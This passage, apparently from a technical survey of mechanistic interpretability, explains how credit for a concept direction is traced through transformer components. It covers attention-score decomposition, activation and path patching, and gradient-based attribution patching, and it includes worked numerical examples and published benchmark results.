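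4. Pick one of these features and split it among the components that wrote it: the embedding, the earlier attention layers and the earlier MLP layers.
5. Write an earlier attention layer's output as sparse features, pick one, and start again from there.

They tried it in GPT-2 Small on "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", tracing a feature in layer 10 at the last token. Of the source positions, "is" contributed the most (0.52), while "friend" contributed 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11. Tracing only one step back would therefore suggest that the name hardly mattered. But at "is", they traced a sparse feature that got part of its value from the attention layer in layer 2, and there they found a feature that responds to words coming right after "Dave". Information about "Dave" had thus reached the end of the sentence through "is".

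The example shows that such a relay exists, but not how much of the signal it carried. The feature traced at "is" contributed 0.06 of the 0.52, while the error term contributed 0.13. The MLP in layer 5 contributed more to that feature than any other single component, and the procedure stops at MLPs because they are not linear in their input.

There are also many possible paths through attention heads, and their number grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They avoid this by breaking the trace at every layer with sparse features. Several heads in one layer may still carry the same link, but no link runs through a chain of heads in different layers. Jantsch and colleagues instead send the target vector back through all the paths at once, which takes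 one forward and one backward pass. This gives a total for each input token but doesn't distinguish a direct path from a relay.

### What fixed attention leaves out

The trace so far takes the attention weights from the run and treats them as constants, so it shows that head A copied sentiment from "loved" but not why the head attended to that word. Jermyn and colleagues call this the core remaining problem in understanding attention. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the final token may simply copy the letter of the right option from earlier in the prompt, and the interesting computation is in choosing which letter to copy.

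A head calculates its attention weights from a query vector q_i at the position it writes to and a key vector k_j at each position it can read from. Both are linear functions of the rescaled stream. Their dot product gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

S_ij = (q_i·k_j) / √n

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)

where n is the length of the query vector. A component can change q_i or k_j without writing anything along d. If attention is fixed, that component gets no credit, however much the score depends on it.

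We can work out how large this omission may be. Write g_j for d·W_O v_j and C for the head's total contribution. If one attention score rises slightly, C changes at the rate

∂C/∂S_ij = A_ij × (g_j − C)

More attention to a token therefore increases the head's output only if the token contributes more per unit of attention than the head's current average. For "loved" the rate is 0.30 × (7.0 − 3.0) = 1.2. For "I" it is 0.55 × (0.2 − 3.0) = −1.54. The token "I" contributes only 0.11, yet head A's output is more sensitive to the attention score of "I" than to the score of "loved". A component that keeps head A from attending more to "I" could be essential for the sentiment score, and a trace with fixed attention would miss it.

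### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

An attention score is linear in the query-side stream when the key side is held constant, and vice versa. Kamath and colleagues use this to split the score itself. They write the streams at both positions as sums of sparse features and multiply out:

S_ij = Σ_f Σ_g (a_f · b_g) × (W_Q u_f)·(W_K w_g) / √n + terms for biases and errors

The activation of feature f at the query position is a_f, and its vector is u_f. For feature g at the key position, the activation is b_g and the vector is w_g. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce queries and keys. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. To choose which heads to examine, they calculate how much of each link between features each head carries. This is the same source-position split, with a later feature's vector in place of d.

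Researchers applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model must continue. Their earlier traces showed only that the model copied "Sally" from the first mention. Splitting the attention scores showed that the heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because later heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

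Another case shows that fixed attention can hide the main step of a computation. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer led to fairly similar features on the word "banana", which didn't explain why the answers differed. They differed because one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another group when it doesn't, and the two groups write different features. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

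Studies of other models found similar results. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines how a model whose attention was made sparse by further training gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". Just five pairs of keys and queries carried 80% of the total attribution from "large" to "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. Kamath and colleagues traced a similar French prompt, where features for "opposite" acted on the query side and features for adjectives acted on the key side. Kissane and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's attention scores into terms on prompts like the one about John and Mary. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance across 100 prompts, and terms involving reconstruction errors explained about 15%.

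The approach has limits. It splits each attention score separately, but each attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens, so one may also need to know why the other tokens scored lower. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for all positions but must still look for such effects by hand. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which adds positional information that the stream doesn't contain. Where the sparse features reconstruct the stream badly, the error terms hide the source. This stopped Kamath and colleagues from finding out how the model recognised the right option in a multiple-choice question.

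*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes query-key interactions without using sparse features. For a chosen property, such as an item's category, the method collects keys that match a query in that property and keys that don't, with everything else the same. For each group, it averages the product q kᵀ, a matrix that records how every query entry combines with every key entry. The difference between the two averages isolates the part of the interaction due to the property. In a small trained model with one head, swapping the parts of two keys that correspond to a property moved all the attention from one token to the other. The method was less reliable when the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had. It also finds only the properties that researchers think to test.

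### Dividing credit among queries, keys and values

The query-key split explains attention scores and the source-position split explains what a head wrote along d, so they don't combine into one ranking of components. UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, puts both on one scale. It first divides a head's credit among source tokens in proportion to their contributions. It then splits each token's share equally among three groups of components, which are those that built the value there, those that built the key there, and those that built the query at the receiving position. Within each group, a component's credit is proportional to its share of the value or the attention score. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

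In the soup example, the 2.1 from "loved" would split into three shares of 0.7. Components at "loved" would get two shares, one for supplying the content that head A reads and one for making "loved" match head A's query. The components at "was" that formed the query would get the third.

Chen and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier researchers had found by intervention that some heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. In 100 prompts, UNPACK always found the suppressing heads on the query side of the copying heads, with a median rank of 1, but found them on the key side in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. It also recovered two other known connections in the expected branch at least 95% of the time.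 These rankings excluded first-layer heads.

Giving each branch a third is a convention, since nothing in the model determines how to split credit between a key and a value. Two other choices matter more for concept directions. After the first step, UNPACK measures contributions to a head's or MLP's whole output, not just the part that affects d, so a component may get credit for writing something unrelated to the concept. It also gives a token's key and query only as much credit as the token contributed. The components that affect how strongly head A attends to "I" would therefore share a small part of 0.11, even though the sensitivity is −1.54. Jantsch and colleagues avoid the second problem by using the factor A_ij × (g_j − C) for the query and key paths, but their credits no longer add up exactly to the total.

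UNPACK can also credit components that are not specific to the task. First-layer components received high credit in the prompts about Alice and Bob, but they did so just as often in matching prompts where no name was repeated. Components that earlier interventions had linked to the task mostly dropped out of the credited components when the repetition was removed, a difference that a single prompt could not have shown.

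## How does patching find components that act through others?

Head A accounts for most of the difference in sentiment between the soup prompt and its negative twin. Direct feature attribution assigns none of this difference to a component that only changes which words head A attends to, and neither does a split by source token with attention fixed. To find such a component, we have to change its output and let the components that read it respond. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another.

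### Patching one component at a time

The procedure takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe for next-token predictions. With a concept score as the metric, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the concept, store each component's output and read the score, s_concept.
2. Do the same for a counterfactual prompt of equal length, which gives s_base.
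3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite one component's output with its stored value from the other run. Let everything after it compute as usual and read s_patched.

Repeating the third step for each component gives a list of scores, which a simple formula puts on a common scale:

normalised effect = (s_patched − s_base) / (s_concept − s_base)

A value of 1 means the patched run scores as high as the concept run, and 0 means it scores as low as the base run. Values can fall outside this range if a component works against the concept. A probe's constant b and the length of d both cancel out of the formula. Pairs whose two scores are close together are best left out, because the small denominator inflates every effect.

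A patch can reveal only components that treat the two prompts differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the original prompt shows where it stores the language and may miss the components that recall the fact. In the soup example, the two prompts differ only in whether they use "loved" or "hated", so patching won't reveal a component that registers that the text is about food.

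Good pairs don't always exist. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared how models handle tense in English and Chinese. English has pairs such as "walk" and "walked", but Chinese verbs have the same form in both tenses, so the researchers had no matching Chinese pairs and also had to use another method.

The soup example can be extended with an early head E that writes at the final "was". E's output is perpendicular to d, so its direct effect on the score is zero. On the positive prompt, however, E's output makes head A's query match positive words, which is why head A gives "loved" 30% of its attention. Patching in E's output from the negative twin moves nearly all of that attention to "I" and lowers head A's contribution from 3.0 to 1.0.

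| Component | Positive prompt | Negative twin | Positive prompt, E patched for all readers | Positive prompt, E patched for head A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| MLP M | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| **Concept score s** | **10.0** | **7.2** | **7.7** | **8.0** |
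| **Normalised effect** | **1.00** | **0.00** | **0.18** | **0.29** |

The fourth column shows the results of ordinary activation patching. Replacing E's output lowers the score by 2.3, which is 82% of the 2.8 gap between the two prompts. E therefore has a large effect on the score, although direct feature attribution assigns it zero.

The patch has to replace E's whole output. Tigges and colleagues also use a narrower version, directional patching, which swaps only the part of an output that lies along d. With d scaled to length one, the new output is

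o − (o·d)d + (o′·d)d

where o′ is the output from the other run. This is useful for testing whether a signal along d matters to later components. It would miss head E, because E's output has no part along d in either run.

### Restricting the patch to one route

We can't tell from the drop of 2.3 how E affects the score, since every later component could read E's changed output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, a component affects the model's output only through a second component. In the other, it affects the model's output directly, and the second component reads what the first one writes and boosts or dampens the result.

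Path patching separates them by changing a component's output for one chosen reader only. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to trace how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John. For the route from head E through head A to the sentiment score, the steps are:

1. Run the positive prompt and the negative twin, and store all the component outputs from both.
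2. Take the residual stream that head A reads on the positive prompt and exchange E's contribution: x′ = x − E_positive + E_negative.
3. Recompute head A from x′, including the normalisation. All components between E and A keep their stored outputs, so the change can reach head A only through the residual stream.
4. Put head A's new output into the positive run, keep the stored outputs of all the other components, and read s.

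In the last column of the table, head A falls to 1.0, no other component changes, and the score is 8.0. The normalised effect is (8.0 − 7.2)/2.8 = 0.29, so changing this one route removes 2.0 of the 2.8 gap, or 71%. The other 0.3 of the total drop came from the response of head B and MLP M.

This method can also measure direct effects. If the route goes straight from a component to the score, the drop is the difference between the first two columns, which is 2.5 for head A, 0.1 for head B and 0.2 for MLP M. These drops add up to the whole gap. If d belongs to a normalised stream, this holds only with the scale σ frozen.

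Studies differ in what they hold fixed. Wang and colleagues held the other attention heads at their stored values but let MLP layers respond, so their "direct" route from one head to another may pass through MLPs. They also recomputed all layers after the receiving head. With their method, MLP M in the soup example would respond to head A's new output. If M fell from 4.0 to 3.9, the route would account for 75% of the gap instead of 71%. Both figures are correct, but they aren't comparable.

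We can patch a head's queries, keys and values separately to find which of them carry another component's effect. Head E's entire effect runs through head A's query.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that freezing the attention weights during the patch separates the routes that run through attention weights from those that run through values. With head A's attention frozen, patching E would leave head A at 3.0, which confirms that E acts by directing attention.

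This is harder in some newer models because several heads share one set of keys. In a model that processes images and text, where four heads share keys, changing the keys would affect all four. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) instead recomputes one head's attention scores with keys from the other run and leaves the other three heads unchanged.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of routes. Their idea is to give every route its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs add to the stream. Read along d, its score is

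s = d·x₀ + d·f₀(x₁) + d·f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

In a normal run, x₀ to x₃ are all the same input. If we use the counterfactual input for x₁ alone, we get the direct effect of f₀. If we use it for x₃ alone, we get the effect of f₀ through f₁. Each further layer doubles the number of copies, so testing every route separately soon becomes impractical.

### Removing the concept or inserting it

So far we have used noising, which removes part of the concept by patching values from the base run into the concept run. In denoising, we instead patch values from the concept run into the base run and see how much of the score returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, since noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the score up and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

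Patching head E gives different results in the two directions. Removing its signal from the positive prompt reduces the gap by 71% through its effect on head A. But inserting E's output from the positive prompt into the negative twin makes head A's query match positive words, and that sentence has none. Head A stays at 0.5 and the score at 7.2, so the normalised effect is zero. Head A needs both E's signal and a word like "loved", so inserting either one alone has no effect.

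The reverse happens when either of two components is enough on its own. Suppose a neuron switches fully on if either of two heads signals a positive tone. Removing one head's signal changes nothing, because the other head keeps the neuron on. Inserting either head's signal into the base run switches the neuron on. Heads that take over when another head fails behave roughly this way.

| How two components feed a third | Remove the concept from one | Insert the concept into one |
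|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | Score falls | No change |
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Score rises |
| Their effects add | Score falls by that component's share | Score rises by that component's share |

If a component writes the score directly, removing its signal and inserting it change the score by equal and opposite amounts, as long as the other writers stay fixed, because s is a sum. For example, removing head A's signal lowers the score by 2.5, and inserting it raises the score by the same amount. The two results can disagree for components one step further back, where a softmax or an MLP combines several signals.

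Inserting a late component can also hide the earlier ones. Head A's output from the positive run already reflects what E and "loved" contributed to it, so patching this output into the twin restores 89% of the gap even though E and "hated" keep their old values. A successful insertion therefore tends to identify the components at one stage of the route from the words to the score, while removal can find components all along it.

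Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both searches and comparing the results. A connection that matters only under removal belongs to an AND, one that matters only under insertion belongs to an OR, and one that matters under both is additive. They tested this in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about Mary and John, by deleting one or two connections into the same component. The results matched what their definitions predict. Deleting two AND connections did about as much damage as deleting one, deleting a single OR connection did little, and deleting two additive connections did much more damage than deleting one.

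The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, and the AND connections typically from heads with different functions. Most published searches only remove signals, so they are likely to miss some of the alternatives. The sorting works only if both searches keep a similar number of connections, since otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong group. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combination of searches.

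### Concept score or logit difference?

Most patching studies have measured the model's output rather than a concept score. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and *HydraHead* (2026) still uses a logit difference. Tigges and colleagues had a sentiment direction but measured all their path patching by the difference between the logits of positive and negative words. Others have used the probability of the right answer, as in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), or the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved.

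The concept score has two advantages for tracing a direction. It is linear in the outputs of the final writers, so their contributions add up. It can also be measured in a middle layer, so the trace excludes later components that only read the direction. For example, a head in a later layer might turn positive sentiment into a higher logit for "great". Patching that head changes the logit difference but can't change a concept score measured ten layers earlier.

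A change in the concept score doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) removed heads whose outputs align with a direction specific to knowledge-based refusals. This generally reduced the projection onto that direction, in most cases by more than removing random heads did. The paper treats this as evidence about the projection, not as a complete account of how the model refuses.

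A logit difference measures an effect on the answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree. However, it doesn't distinguish the components that write a concept from those that read it, and it misses writers whose signal never reaches the answer. It can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. In a denoising experiment, the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, so damage may lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery.

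Using both metrics helps sort the components. A component that moves the concept score but not the logit difference may write a signal that the model doesn't use for this answer. One that moves only the logit difference may read d, or may affect the answer by a route that doesn't involve d.

Probabilities are harder to interpret than logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A probability also can't fall below zero, so components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer can be hard to detect this way. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 Small, where one head is known to lower the logit of the correct name. That name already had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching the head lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to pass their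 cut-off, but they detected the head when they measured the logit difference instead.

They found a similar discrepancy when they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The last subject token mattered 4.33 times as much as the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. The prompts and patches were the same, so the choice of metric alone changed where the fact seemed to be stored.

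Only a few studies have used a projection as the metric. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) projects activations onto the output vector of a sparse feature and looks for the heads that drive it, using gradients instead of separate patches. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) patches reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. A reward model's score is the projection of its final stream onto a fixed vector, so the projection is also the model's output.

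Nadaf compared patching with direct attribution along that vector in two models with 8 billion parameters. He took one pair of good and bad answers from each of three categories and ranked all 64 attention and MLP layers by both methods. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one case, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions, while the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects.

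We would expect some disagreement, since direct attribution leaves out indirect effects. Nadaf also suggests that parallel routes compensate when a late MLP changes. That can't explain the near-zero effect of the very last MLP, because only a normalisation step comes after it. The choice of baseline is a more likely reason. If this layer writes roughly the same amount for both answers, its contribution is large relative to zero, but patching it changes nothing. The large effects of the first layers are also hard to interpret, because good and bad answers differ in many words as well as in quality. With just three pairs per model, the exact correlations mean little.

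### Working backward from the score

To trace a whole route, we start at the score and treat each component that we find as the next receiver:

1. Patch every component's direct route to the score and keep those with large effects. In the soup example, this leaves head A.
2. Look at what head A attends to and copies, to decide which of its inputs to search.
3. Patch every earlier component's route into head A's queries, keys or values, and read the effect on s. This step finds head E.
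4. Treat head E as the receiver and repeat until the trace reaches the words of the prompt.

Because we always read the effect at s, a component that strongly changes an unimportant head still gets a low value.

Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each prompt with three random ones and first patched every head's direct route to the logits at the last token. Three heads in the last layers clearly pushed the output towards the right name, and two pushed against it. The researchers called the first three name movers because they attended to the right name and copied it. Next they looked for what directs the name movers' attention. They searched only the queries, reasoning that the values just copy names and that the keys, formed early in the sentence, probably contain little about the task. They found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They kept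 tracing back in this way and identified 26 heads in total.

Patching that isn't restricted to particular paths can miss important heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole head outputs in the same model, using prompts that differed in the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name movers. Other ways of changing the names revealed all three. Path patching is therefore not the only way to find the missed heads, but a single sweep with one kind of prompt pair is weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

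Each step needs a cut-off for what counts as a large effect, and the cut-off largely determines how big the final circuit is. Tigges and colleagues first kept the four heads that lowered the logit difference by at least 5%, and a further step with lower cut-offs brought their sentiment circuit to nine heads. Zhang and Nanda kept heads whose effects were more than two standard deviations from the average. Under that rule, whether a head is kept depends on the other heads' effects, since a few very large ones raise the standard deviation and can leave moderate ones below the cut-off.

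A fixed cut-off works well when a few components account for most of the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small continues a range of numbers after phrases like "The organization estimates that 40-". They ranked the 144 heads by their individual effects and added them to the circuit one at a time. The first two heads recovered 72.8% by their measure, and the first eight recovered 98.0%.

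The writing can also be spread across many more components. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the strongest head accounted for 11.7% of a measure of how specifically heads write onto a refusal direction. The top ten heads accounted for 45%, and it took 67 to reach 80%. The MLP layers, which this ranking leaves out, did 38% of the writing. A cut-off of 5% per component would give a short list here and omit most of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend treating circuit size and recovered performance as a trade-off, so that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

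Using the same prompts to rank components and to choose how many to keep favours components that scored well by chance. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* avoids this by using three sets of prompt pairs. The researchers patch each of the model's 1,152 heads individually on the first set and rank them. On the second set, they patch the top heads together in groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 128 for most of the patches, and use the results to choose a group. They then test the chosen heads once on the third set.

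## Can gradients stand in for patching, and how much do they save?

Patching a model's 1,152 heads one at a time takes 1,152 runs for every pair of prompts, and patching finer components takes far more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. If each neuron at each token counts separately, there are 2.7 billion activations to patch. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, uses a gradient to estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

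### One gradient for every component

Treat the concept score s as a function of one component's output a. Activation patching measures the exact change s(a_other) − s(a), where a_other is the output from the other run. The gradient ∂s/∂a lists how fast s changes as each entry of a changes slightly. If s followed a straight line between the two outputs, the change would be the distance times the slope:

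effect ≈ (a_other − a)·∂s/∂a

A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives ∂s/∂a for every component at once. The estimate therefore takes two forward passes to store the outputs on both prompts, one backward pass from s, and one dot product per component.

For the last component that writes before the chosen layer, the gradient is d and the estimate is exact. In the soup example, the estimate for MLP M is −0.2, the same as path patching gives for its direct route. For an earlier component, the gradient also has a term for each later component that reads its output, so the estimate can capture the effect of head E, which acts only through head A.

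The size of the estimate may still be wrong. Patching E moved nearly all of head A's attention from "loved" to "I". To do that, the patch must lower the attention score of "loved" by about 3.93 and raise that of "I" by about 0.43. Head A's contribution changes at a rate of 1.2 for the first score and −1.54 for the second, so the estimate is

1.2 × (−3.93) + (−1.54) × 0.43 ≈ −5.4

The true change was −2.0. The weight on "loved" starts at 0.30 and can't fall below zero, but the straight line continues past that point.

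### Flat regions and integrated gradients

The opposite error is more dangerous, because it can hide an important component. Suppose a writer adds 4/(1 + exp(−a)) to the score, where a is a single number that equals 4 in the run under study and −4 in the other run. This S-shaped curve levels off at both ends. The writer adds 3.93 in the first run and 0.07 in the second, so the true change is −3.86. But the slope at a = 4 is only 0.071, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.071 = −0.57, which misses 85% of the effect. Starting from the other run doesn't help, because the curve is equally flat at −4.

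If only one token's key changes, the attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of its attention score. The component that writes the concept direction could be a head with saturated attention, meaning that almost all of its attention is on one token. This head would add 4.0 along the direction if all of its attention were on that token.

Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the slope at K points between the two runs:

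effect ≈ (a_other − a)·(1/K) Σ_k ∂s/∂a, with the gradient taken at a + ((k − ½)/K)(a_other − a)

In the example, one point in the middle gives −8.0, because the curve is steepest there. Two points give −3.36 and five give −3.87. The average approaches the exact effect as K grows, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. A handful of points may be enough. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies the method with seven points to small trained additions to a model's layers, and reports that the estimate had settled by four.

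The guarantee holds only if one component changes at a time while the rest of the model responds, which takes K backward passes per component. Changing the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other takes only K backward passes in total, because each pass gives the gradients for every component. But all the components then change together, so the average is not guaranteed to match the effect of patching one of them alone.

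### Repairing attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues studied when attribution patching misses important components in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Many of the missed components were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the S-curve example, the attention weight falls from 0.982 to 0.018, and multiplying this change by 4 gives the correct −3.86. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

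It would also give the correct −2.0 for a patch of head A's query. It wouldn't fix the estimate for head E, because the gradient from head A back to E's output still passes through the softmax. A trace could therefore give the correct effect for head A's query but the wrong one for head E, which set that query.

Cancellation between paths causes a different failure, in which a small error in one path becomes a large relative error in the total. Later heads erased 4.5 of the 5.0 that head C wrote, so C's total effect was 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the erasure by 10%, it becomes 4.95, and C's estimated effect falls to 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

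To find such components, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the component's own layer. In a 32-layer model where the erasing heads all sit in one layer, blocking that layer gives C an estimate of 5.0, and the average over all passes rises from 0.05 to about 0.21. This is still too low, but it makes C easier to notice. Because the absolute values discard the sign, one has to patch C to learn whether it raises or lowers the score. Kramár and colleagues found that blocking gradients this way helps less when they average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

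Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones exactly, which shows which ones were ranked too high. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this as common practice. Components that the ranking missed are harder to find, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect still missing.

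### Counting the runs

Consider a model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP. It has 1,056 components if we ignore the embedding and don't separate token positions. For one pair of prompts, the methods need roughly the following:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Direct feature attribution | 1 forward, or 2 to compare with the other prompt |
| Activation patching | 1,056 forward, plus 2 to store the outputs |
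| Path patching between all pairs | up to 557,000 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points, whole input moved | about 10 times as much as attribution patching |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points, one component at a time | about 10,560 forward and backward |

The path-patching figure is the number of pairs of components, 1,056 × 1,055 / 2 = 557,040. Heads in the same layer can't read one another's output, so excluding those pairs leaves about 541,000. Working backward from the score avoids having to patch most of them.

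A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes in total. Patching every component takes more than 250 times as much. If the concept score is measured at a middle layer, all of these methods can stop at that layer.

Exact patching is safer for whole heads and short prompts, where a thousand runs are often feasible. The computation saved by using gradients matters when we treat token positions, neurons or sparse features separately. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradients to work better for small components. Patching a whole layer changes the residual stream more, and the linear approximation is less accurate over larger changes.

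### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of the true effects. The score was the log-probability of the correct next token. These are some of their results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
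|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, continuing with a larger number | 44.1% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

The integrated gradients here move one head at a time, so with enough points they should approach the exact effect. On the factual prompts, either ten points weren't enough or something else added to the error. The researchers swapped names in the first task but put a random token into the factual and number prompts, so part of the difference between tasks may come from the larger and less natural change.

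The second-order correction adds a term for how quickly the slope itself changes:

effect ≈ δ·∂s/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a_other − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of s. In the S-curve example, the new term is −2.18, which brings the estimate from −0.57 to −2.74. Splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one brings it closer still. A single step can also overshoot. In Pythia-410M on the name task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

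Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's curvature made the estimates much worse.

They use the size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. In the S-curve example, this ratio is 2.18/0.57, or about 3.9, far above their suggested cut-off of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half exceeded the cut-off, but only 36% of the estimates above it were that bad. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one head that detects repeated names by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th. The warning sign flagged this error, and the correction moved the head up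 to 12th.

These repairs take far more compute than a single gradient, because each component needs its own second derivative. In models with at least 8 billion parameters, the single-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Integrated gradients with ten points per head would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

Another approach is to patch a small sample of components and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Their method sorts a layer's neurons by estimated effect and patches a few from each part of the ranking. It adds the median error of that sample to the estimate for every unpatched neuron, then uses the remaining budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

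In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches for the 14,336 neurons in a layer, this correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly improved the estimated sizes of the smaller ones. The sample has to be representative, since the results got worse in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

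They also tried reusing errors from earlier prompts to correct a component's average effect over a whole dataset. This correction removed 75% to 79% of the error on factual prompts in two models, but in one of those models it increased the error on the name task by 52%. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore needs checking on others.

### Results on a shared benchmark

Accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that the top components work together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test this with a benchmark of four tasks and four main models. Each method ranks the connections between components. The test keeps the top share of them, replaces everything else with values from a counterfactual prompt, and measures the difference m between the logits of two answers:

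faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

A value of 1 means the kept connections reproduce the full model's preference, and 0 means they do no better than keeping none. The benchmark repeats this measurement while keeping from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, then averages the distance from 1, so a lower average is better.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice |
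|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too costly | too costly |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

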